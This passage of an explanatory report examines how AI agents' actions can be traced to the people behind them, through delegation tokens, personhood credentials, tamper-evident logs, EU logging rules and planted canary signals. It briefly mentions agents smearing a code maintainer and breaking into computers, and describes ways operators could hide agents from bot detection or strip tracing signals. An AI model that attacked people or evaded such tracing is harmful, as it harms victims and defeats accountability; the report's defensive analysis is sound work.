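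This would help somewhat with vague instructions. No website can check whether a post fits the property developer's instruction to "improve our chances of approval", but the developer would also have had to sign a permission to publish from several accounts without human approval. The planning official could use that permission as evidence of control and carelessness. It wouldn't prove that the developer wanted a smear, and a cautious developer could sign a harmless-looking permission and give the agent its real instructions separately.

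The tokens are also only as reliable as the identity check at the start. South and colleagues would let people use an ordinary email account for this check, and an account opened in a false name would still produce valid signatures. Privacy is another problem, because the identity provider could track which sites a person's agents visit.

### When the agent hires another agent

The café owner's agent finds a machine for £2,800. The dealer doesn't deliver, so the agent hires another company's delivery agent and passes on part of its own permission. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed standard, requires that an agent never pass on more authority than it has. The delivery agent can therefore spend at most the remaining £200.

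The courier's website now has to check that the café owner authorised the buying agent and that the buying agent authorised the delivery agent. If the delivery agent tries to add £350 of insurance, the website should refuse. It should also refuse if the café owner cancelled her permission on Wednesday, even though the delivery agent's own token is valid until Friday. South and colleagues also propose that the delivery agent restate its limits in precise form for approval and provide a receipt afterwards.

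This doesn't work yet on the open web. According to *AI Identity* (2026), no standard ready for everyday use lets every site along such a chain trace the authority back to the original human. The courier would probably see only an account held by the delivery agent's company, and anyone with a complaint would have to work backwards from one company to the next. A principal could add agents to a chain to make themselves harder to trace, as others do with shell companies. A working standard would make this harder to do with agents than with companies, because a website could turn away any agent with a gap in its chain before the agent did anything.

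### An agent, a person or a named person

A website's operator may want to know whether a visitor is an agent, whether the agent acts for a real person, or who that person is. Each question needs a different kind of proof.

| What the website learns | How the agent can prove it | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The visitor is an agent | The company that makes the agent signs its traffic | Which customer is using it |
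| A real person stands behind it | The agent carries proof of a personhood credential | Who the person is |
| Which person stands behind it | The agent carries a delegation token tied to a checked identity | Whether that person is the real principal |

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes how someone could prove that they are a real person without revealing anything else. An issuer, such as a government office, checks that the applicant exists and doesn't already have one of its credentials. The holder can then show any website that they have a valid credential by using a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving a statement without disclosing the information behind it. The holder has a different pseudonym on each website, so websites can't link the accounts, even with the issuer's help. But each website can count how many accounts the holder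 has opened there with one credential.

An agent could carry such a proof from its principal. If the agent caused trouble and the principal did nothing about it, the website could suspend the principal, who couldn't simply return under a new name. A seller could also find out that five agents making suspiciously low offers all belonged to one buyer.

The manufacturer that opened 5,000 accounts to object to a pollution limit would need many accomplices if the comment site accepted credentials from four issuers and allowed one account per credential. Each person could open at most four accounts, so the manufacturer would have to borrow credentials from at least 1,250 people. Paying them would be expensive, and any of them might reveal the scheme.

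A personhood credential wouldn't tell the planning official whom to sue, as Adler and colleagues acknowledge. It could also exclude the roughly 850 million people who have no official identity document.

*AICID* (2026) proposes public identifiers for AI systems that write scientific papers. A human would have to log in with an ORCID, a researcher ID number, before registering an AI author. If a paper contained invented data, readers would know whom to ask. However, logging in proves only that someone controls an ORCID account. Researchers open these accounts themselves, so someone could still register an AI author under a false name.

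### A name split between two agencies

China has built a national system that keeps an agent's principal anonymous to businesses but not to the state. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan et al., 2026) describes the design of the system, which the government planned to open to the public in the third quarter of 2026.

The Ministry of Public Security verifies who a person is but doesn't know which agents are theirs. The State Information Center, another government body, knows which pseudonym each agent belongs to but not the person's name. The agent signs each request when a service requires it. After a crime, investigators would trace the signed request to the agent, get the pseudonym from the Center, and then get the name from the Ministry.

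Several of the paper's authors work for organisations involved in running the system, but they openly acknowledge its main weakness. Only rules and separate management keep the two halves apart, so a state that can compel both agencies can identify anyone. He and colleagues reply that compelling both would at least leave a record at each. That record would do little to help a man whose government jails him for publishing videos of police beatings, especially if the police ministry held half of the identifying information. They suggest choosing between designs according to whether people have more to fear from companies or from the state.

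He and colleagues also warn about "straw principals", people who register an agent that serves someone else. The system would correctly identify the registered person, but that person might know no more than a nominee director does.

### Where things stand in 2026

Much of the technology for tying an agent to a person exists, but few rules require anyone to use it. At a meeting in Singapore in May 2026, AI companies, academics and government institutes included traceable identity among ten principles for managing the risks of agents, so that people could establish which agent did what, for whom and with what authority.

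The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which publishes widely used technical standards, began a project on agent identity and authorization in 2026. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, take this as a sign that authoritative American standards are coming.

Some companies have adopted Web Bot Auth, an emerging standard in which an agent signs its requests and the website checks the signature against a published key. ChatGPT Agent's signatures use the same underlying method.

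Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to make sure people know when they are dealing directly with an AI system, unless this is obvious. It doesn't require them to reveal whom the system is acting for. Scott Shambaugh knew MJ Rathbun was an agent when it attacked him, but that didn't help him find its operator.

In 2026, China's internet regulator called for a central platform where people could look up an agent's developer and certifications. None of these measures legally requires every agent to be registered.

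The best independent measure of how many agents identify themselves is still the count by Staufer and colleagues, who found that seven of 30 products did. The count doesn't measure what share of agents' website visits can be verified, and the figure may have changed since 2025. Nearly all of the products relied on three families of models, GPT, Claude and Gemini. If the three companies behind those models required IDs, they could quickly cover most commercial agents, though not agents that run on openly available models.

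### What happened with phone calls

Telephone companies have had a similar problem with callers who fake their numbers. Since 2021, the US communications regulator, the FCC, has required large phone companies to use a system called STIR/SHAKEN to sign calls on the internet-based parts of their networks. The company where a call starts gives it one of three levels of assurance.

| Level | What the company vouches for |
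|---|---|
| A (full) | It knows the customer, and the customer has the right to use the number shown |
| B (partial) | It knows the customer, but not whether the customer may use that number |
| C (gateway) | It knows only where the call entered its network, such as from a foreign carrier |

Even level A doesn't mean that the call is honest, or tell the person who answers who is calling.

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a recorded call in which an AI clone of President Biden's voice urged them to save their vote for November. The caller ID showed the number of a former head of the state's Democratic Party, who was not involved. Lingo Telecom, the company that put the calls on the network, had signed them at level A, relying on its customer's assurances.

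An industry group that traces illegal calls followed these back from carrier to carrier to Lingo. Lingo's customer was a Texas company, Life Corporation, which was also only an intermediary. The next link came from Paul Carpenter, a magician in New Orleans, who told NBC News that a political consultant named Steve Kramer had paid him $150 to make the recording. Kramer then admitted he was behind the calls. He had done work for Dean Phillips, one of Biden's rivals, but said he had acted on his own, and Phillips's campaign condemned the calls.

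The FCC fined Kramer $6 million for faking the number. Lingo paid $1 million in a settlement and agreed to check its customers more carefully. But in June 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of all criminal charges, which were for voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. He had testified that he wanted to warn people about AI. After the verdict he said he wouldn't pay the fine.

Agent IDs could fail in the same way. If a company signs for an agent without checking its customer, websites might trust a dishonest agent more than they would have without the signature. Penalties like Lingo's give the signer a reason to check. Kramer's case also shows that identifying a principal isn't enough to hold them accountable. He had admitted both identity and control, but prosecutors still couldn't persuade a jury that he was guilty of a crime, and the FCC still had to collect its fine.

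### Agents that don't enrol

Websites and other services can refuse or restrict agents that don't have an ID. This is the usual reply to the obvious objection that someone planning a smear or a fraud won't register their agent. Chan and colleagues suggest that a telephone service could demand an ID before giving an agent a line, and that a payment service could slow down agents without an ID. In their 2025 paper, they add that websites could build separate entrances for agents. If these were faster and more reliable than pages designed for humans, honest agents would have a reason to use them, and the website could ask for an ID there.

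Adler and colleagues expect personhood credentials to benefit from the same sort of pressure that helped encryption spread across the web. Browsers warned people about websites without a valid certificate, which gave websites a strong reason to get one. Similarly, once most trustworthy principals use personhood credentials, people will begin to suspect those who don't. The suspicion will sometimes be unfair, since a whistleblower may have a good reason to give no proof.

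A serious weakness of the reply is that an agent without an ID can pretend to be human. For *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a test website where seven AI agents and 56 students booked flights, shopped and posted on a forum. Cloudflare, which protects many websites from bots, detected only one of the agents. The researchers' own program detected all seven by examining how visitors typed, scrolled and moved the mouse. For example, some agents pasted their text, while others pressed keys less than ten milliseconds apart, far faster than the students did.

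Websites could detect agents much better than they do now, but this may not last, because the agents in the test were ordinary products and most made little effort to look human. Someone who wanted to avoid detection could add pauses and typing mistakes. If websites could no longer tell agents from people, they might ask every visitor to prove that they were a person, which would burden everyone and exclude people without documents. South Korea's experience with real names is a warning against doing this by collecting everyone's identity.

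How well refusal works also depends on what the agent needs from its target. An agent that buys something, places a phone call or opens an account needs another party to cooperate, and that party can set conditions. BOSSAI's agents broke into computers, so an ID requirement for authorized access would not have stopped them. MJ Rathbun falls in between. GitHub could have required an ID before letting the agent submit code, but the operator might have given a false name or published the attack on a site with looser rules.

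Chan and colleagues recommend trying IDs first where agents can do the most damage, such as when they make large payments or contact people, and still letting agents without IDs use services. This is sensible because a universal requirement would burden millions of harmless users. People who run their own agents would also need an easy way to get an ID, or they would have to rent agents from large companies. Providing IDs needn't be difficult, judging by Let's Encrypt, a service that automates certificates for websites.

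The property developer could still get around a limited rule, because he needs only one post and could pay someone else to enrol the agent. The website would then have that person's name on file instead of the developer's, but that person would know who had paid them.

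## Logs and tracing after the fact

An ID ties an agent to a person before the agent acts. If the agent had no ID, or used someone else's, investigators have to use the records it left to trace it back to a person.

### What a log has to record

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), describes an AI agent as a loop run by a program called the harness. The model plans a step in text, and the harness turns that text into an action and returns the result to the model. To reconstruct what an agent did, an investigator needs the instruction that started the loop and a record of each pass through it.

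| Record | What it helps to establish | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction, and any later changes to it | What the principal wanted | Operator; also the model provider, if the text went to the model |
| Model calls (text in and out) | What the agent had read, and how it got from the goal to the act | Model provider and operator |
| Tool use (each command and its result) | What the agent did | Operator; the site acted upon sees only its own side |
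| Human approvals | Whether anyone could have stopped the act, and who let it go ahead | Operator |
| Hand-offs to other agents | Who passed the task on, and with what permission | Each operator holds its own half |
| Times | Which records belong together | Everyone, by their own clocks |
| Account | Whom to ask first | Model provider; the site has a different account |

The harness is the best place to keep a full log, because nearly everything passes through it. Tools for recording prompts and tool calls already exist, but *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) notes that they are mainly used for debugging and monitoring. The operator also usually controls the machine the harness runs on, so an operator who doesn't want a log can turn it off.

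Hand-offs between agents are easy to lose track of. If the property developer's agent pays another company's agent to write the posts about the planning official, the developer's log ends with the request and the other company's log begins with it. Unless both logs include a shared reference, such as the credential that passed on the permission, someone has to match them by time and wording. The times can be wrong too. If the website's clock runs two minutes slow, a post will seem to have appeared before the model wrote it.

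### A chain of fingerprints

An operator in trouble has a reason to edit the log. A tamper-evident log makes such edits detectable, though it doesn't prevent them. For each entry, a program calculates a hash, a short fingerprint of text, from the entry and the previous entry's hash. This chains the entries together.

A toy system computes each new entry's fingerprint by multiplying the previous fingerprint by 7, adding the number of letters in the new entry, and keeping the last two digits of the result. For the first entry, the previous fingerprint is zero.

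| Entry | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| Goal: win approval | 0 × 7 + 15 = 15 | 15 |
| Draft post on official | 15 × 7 + 19 = 124 | 24 |
| Publish post | 24 × 7 + 11 = 179 | 79 |

Suppose the developer later changes the second entry to "Draft letter to official", which has 21 letters. Its fingerprint should now be 26, but the log has 24. If the developer corrects that, the third fingerprint should be 93, but the log has 79. To hide any change, the developer therefore has to redo every later entry.

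The toy rule is easy to cheat, because any other 19-letter text would fit the second row. Real logs use a function such as SHA-256, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same fingerprint. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that also numbers the rows, so a checking program can report missing or altered ones.

But someone who controls the whole file can recalculate every fingerprint in it. The developer's false log would then end in 93, and every step would appear valid. The change can be detected only if someone else kept a copy of the original final fingerprint, 79. Operators can deposit the latest fingerprint with an outsider every hour or day without handing over the log.

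Chaining fingerprints is not a new technique. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces it to work by Haber and Stornetta on time-stamping documents, and notes that a public log of website certificates already uses a related design across the internet. A draft internet standard would apply chained fingerprints, and optionally digital signatures, to AI agents' logs.

### What a sealed log can leave out

A chain protects only the entries that someone wrote down. If the developer's harness never records "Publish post", the log and the outsider's copy both end at 24, so they match and the omission goes undetected. The chain also can't detect an entry that was false from the start.

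*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) reports an experiment on this weakness, in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into the log that an agent's harness kept about itself. The chain of fingerprints flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the harness flagged all 28.

An operator's log is therefore much better evidence of guilt than of innocence. One genuine entry can prove that an agent did something forbidden, but to show that it didn't, an operator needs independent records in which any such act would have appeared. A perfectly sealed log from the developer with no order to smear the official is weak evidence that nobody gave one, since the order could have gone through another agent or been given by phone.

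One way to keep an outside log is to make the agent ask permission from a separate machine before it uses any tool, and have that machine record each decision. This works well when a company is checking on its own staff and their agents. It helps the planning official less, because the developer would own the separate machine too. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) likewise points out that when an operator runs its own log, outsiders still have to trust the operator to keep it honestly. The official is better off with records held by companies that have no stake in the dispute, such as the model provider and the website.

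### The EU's logging rules

The EU's AI Act requires logs only for "high-risk" systems, which fall into two groups. The first, listed in Annex III, includes AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. The second, under Annex I, is AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*). Article 19 requires the company that supplies the system to keep the logs under its control for at least six months (activemind.legal). Article 26 places the same duty on deployers, the Act's word for operators (European Commission, *Article 26*). Other laws, especially on data protection, can lengthen or shorten this period.

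These logs are meant to show whether a system is working safely, so they may not identify a principal. Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Those logs must include who checked each result. The appliedAI Institute notes that the Act doesn't specify what data other systems must record. The Act doesn't require chained fingerprints either.

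None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the Annex III systems and a year later for the products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 because the technical standards and national authorities were behind schedule. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The list of amendments in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the wording of the three articles stayed the same.

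Even after those dates, the rules won't cover most of the agents in the cases so far. An agent that writes blog posts or fixes code is probably not high-risk. A hobbyist may not count as a deployer at all, because the definition quoted on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12* page excludes personal, non-professional use. The duties fall on companies that supply or use high-risk systems, so merely hosting a general-purpose model doesn't trigger them.

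The 2026 regulation did give the EU's AI Office one useful power. For the systems it supervises, the office can order a company to keep any data needed to check compliance with the Act. That could stop the company from deleting evidence on its usual schedule. But the office may use the data it collects only for the purposes of the Act, so the planning official couldn't rely on this power to build a defamation case.

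### Marking what the agent reads

Even if the model provider has kept a log for its own reasons, the official can't connect the posts she has to the account the provider has on record. If she asks the right provider, it still can't tell which of its thousands of active sessions wrote something false about her.

Watermarks and log searches are of limited use for tracing harm to a particular customer. A watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in a model's output, can at best show which model wrote a text, and many thousands of customers share that model. A provider could search its logs for the exact wording of harmful posts, but this doesn't work when the harm is a break-in or a phone call, or when the wording changed before publication.

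Chocron and colleagues propose sending a signal the other way. An authorised body, such as the police or a website's abuse team, puts something distinctive where the agent will read it. The agent passes what it reads to the model, so the signal ends up in the provider's log next to an account name. They call the signal a canary. In the official's case, the four steps of their protocol might go like this:

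1. The website's abuse team sees that the agent answers replies to its posts. It writes a reply that mentions a made-up file number, KX-4471-B, and the agent reads it at 14:06.
2. The team sends the number to each participating model provider and asks for a search of sessions active between 14:04 and 14:08.
3. Each provider searches its own logs for those four minutes. The team never sees anyone else's sessions.
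4. One provider finds the number in a session that belongs to the developer's company. It can warn the customer or suspend the account itself, or pass the result on for a legal investigation.

The search takes little work because the window is short and the provider has to check only the sessions active during it. Nobody has to register an agent in advance, and agents don't have to reveal their owners to every site they visit.

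If the agent doesn't accept messages, the authority has to guess where it will go next. For example, an agent working through a company's staff list will probably reach the next name on it. If the guess is wrong, the agent never reads the signal and the search finds nothing, but it doesn't implicate anyone else.

The signal doesn't always have to be planted, because any long enough text the agent has already read can serve as one if no other session contained it at the time. For example, Scott Shambaugh's written rejection of MJ Rathbun's code might have worked if a provider still had the log.

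A file number is a good signal because it is very unlikely to turn up by chance. But it can get lost before it reaches the model, even when the operator isn't hiding anything. Speech-recognition software may transcribe it wrongly, and an agent that summarises long pages may leave it out. A determined operator can also remove it.

The alternative is a signal made of broader features, such as a caller's mood or the layout of a web page. Each feature is common, so the authority draws up a list and secretly picks several at random. The provider then looks for sessions that contain most of them. Suppose each feature appears in 12% of ordinary conversations, independently of the others. Out of 10,000 ordinary conversations, about 140 would contain at least three of a particular five features, compared with 1,200 that would contain any given one.

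### How well the signals worked

Chocron and colleagues tested both kinds of signal in conversations, on web pages and in security exercises. The conversations were synthetic and had 12 turns each, with about 180,000 innocent ones for comparison. The web tests used pages from a public web archive, with about 200,000 unmarked pages for comparison. In the security exercises, an agent had to break into purpose-built websites and find a hidden piece of text.

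When the operator wasn't resisting, the search found every code that the researchers put into a conversation or a server's reply in the exercises. On web pages, success depended on where they put the code. The eight best-placed codes each got through more than 60% of the time, even when another AI model first extracted the page's contents.

The broader features gave less certain results. The table shows one setting for each test, with five features in each signal. The last column covers the case where an operator knew the full list of possible features but not which five the authority had picked.

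| Test | Marked sessions found | Innocent sessions matched | Marked sessions found despite resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 96.4% | 1.5% | 19.2% |
| Web pages | 96.9% | 10.6% | 93.9% |
| Security exercises | 96.4% | 3.6% | 71.4% |

Resistance worked much better in conversations than on web pages, which repeat the same features in many places. More features helped, and in another test with nine features in each conversation, resistance lowered the share found from 100% to 84.7%.

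Resisting also made the agents worse at their work. In one set of security exercises, the agent's success rate fell from 39% to 17%. The surest form of resistance tested prevented any match, but the agent had to give up 84% of ordinary conversations. A scammer might not accept that loss, but someone who needs only one smear might, because they can tolerate a slow and unreliable agent.

These results come from the researchers' own data, not from a provider's live traffic. The marked web pages and exercise sessions were also longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to find. The false-match rate for the security exercises was measured on only 150 innocent sessions, so one more false match would have raised it by 0.7 percentage points.

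### Why a match is only a lead

A method that finds 96.4% of the right conversations and wrongly matches 1.5% of the others is too unreliable to convict someone, because the provider is looking for one conversation among thousands of innocent ones.

Suppose 10,000 conversations are active in the time window and one of them belongs to the agent. The search will probably find it, but at a false-match rate of 1.5%, it will also flag about 150 unrelated ones. The provider can require a closer match, and in a stricter setting with nine features, the false-match rate fell to 0.20%, but the search missed about a fifth of the marked conversations.

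| | Looser setting | Stricter setting |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of finding the right conversation | 96.4% | 79.0% |
| False-match rate | 1.5% | 0.20% |
| Innocent matches among 10,000 | About 150 | About 20 |
| Chance that a match picked at random is the right one | About 1 in 157 | About 1 in 26 |

Even these odds hold only if the agent uses this provider. If the authority has to ask five companies, at least four of the lists will normally contain only innocent people. The lists also grow with traffic. If a million conversations were active in the window, the stricter setting would produce about 2,000 innocent matches.

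The authority could repeat the test with newly chosen features. If the errors were independent, two rounds at the looser setting would leave two or three innocent conversations out of 10,000, and would still find the right one about 93% of the time. The errors probably aren't fully independent, since a long and varied conversation is likely to match twice. The agent also has to stay in the conversation long enough for a second round.

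A match therefore justifies an inquiry but proves nothing by itself. The inquiry may be quick, since one of the listed sessions might contain a draft of the post about the official, written a minute before the post appeared. That draft would be far stronger evidence than the match.

A matching file number is better evidence than a matching set of features, but it proves only that a session read the marked text. If the text was on a public page, an agent run by a journalist or a search company might have read it in the same few minutes.

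Under Article 26 of the EU AI Act, police who search recordings for a suspect's face may not make a decision that has harmful legal consequences for someone based solely on the software's match. The same rule would make sense for agents.

### Agents that leave no trail to follow

Chocron and colleagues' method requires a model provider that keeps logs, so they exclude agents like BOSSAI's, whose models run on the operator's own computer. The method can still work with some openly available models, because many people rent access to them from hosting companies, which can keep logs like any other provider.

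If the operator spreads the work over several providers, as MJ Rathbun's did, the provider that receives the signal may hold only a harmless part of the work. A provider in a country that doesn't cooperate could ignore the request.

Tracing may also fail if it starts too late. The proposal assumes that providers keep logs for a limited period, and a search for broader features may rely on temporary data that providers delete sooner. Someone who learns of a smear three months later may find that the log has been deleted and the agent no longer reads anything.

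The researchers also assume that the provider is honest, which is reasonable when the provider had no part in the incident. In the Hugging Face break-in, however, OpenAI was both the provider and the operator, so a request to search the logs would have gone to the company under investigation.

Even a perfect search identifies only an account, which may belong to a consultant or a shell company. The official would know whom to question next, but she would still have to show who was behind the account and what they wanted.

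### Who may ask for a search

The same method could unmask people with good reasons to hide. An engineer might use an agent to send reporters evidence of faked brake tests. If her employer learned the agent's address, it could send the agent a message containing a file number, then ask the provider whose agent received it. A man who uses an agent to publish videos of police beatings would be in more danger, because the police could send the agent a marked video and present their request to the provider as part of a criminal investigation.

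Chocron and colleagues want providers to accept requests only from authorised bodies with a legitimate reason, to limit how many each body can make, and to keep a record of them for auditors. But their list of possible authorities is broad, including platform abuse teams and infrastructure companies as well as the police. An abuse team needs to be able to stop a harmful agent quickly, but it doesn't need the customer's name to do that. The provider could warn the customer or suspend the account on reasonable suspicion, and give out the name only when an independent court orders it.

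The search also intrudes on innocent customers' privacy. The authority sees none of their sessions, but the provider's software has to scan every session in the window. At the looser setting, the provider's staff might then read parts of 150 strangers' conversations to find the right one, including some about an illness or a divorce. The stricter setting exposes far fewer people but misses the culprit more often, so it seems the better default for anything less than serious harm.

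Keeping logs for longer would help victims who complain late, but it would also give hackers and hostile governments more to take. *aiAuthZ* partly addresses this with a system that erases the contents of old entries but keeps their fingerprints and the outcome of each decision, so the chain can still be verified. An investigator could still prove that an agent took an action at a certain time, but could not recover the wording of the instruction, which is what the planning official needs most.
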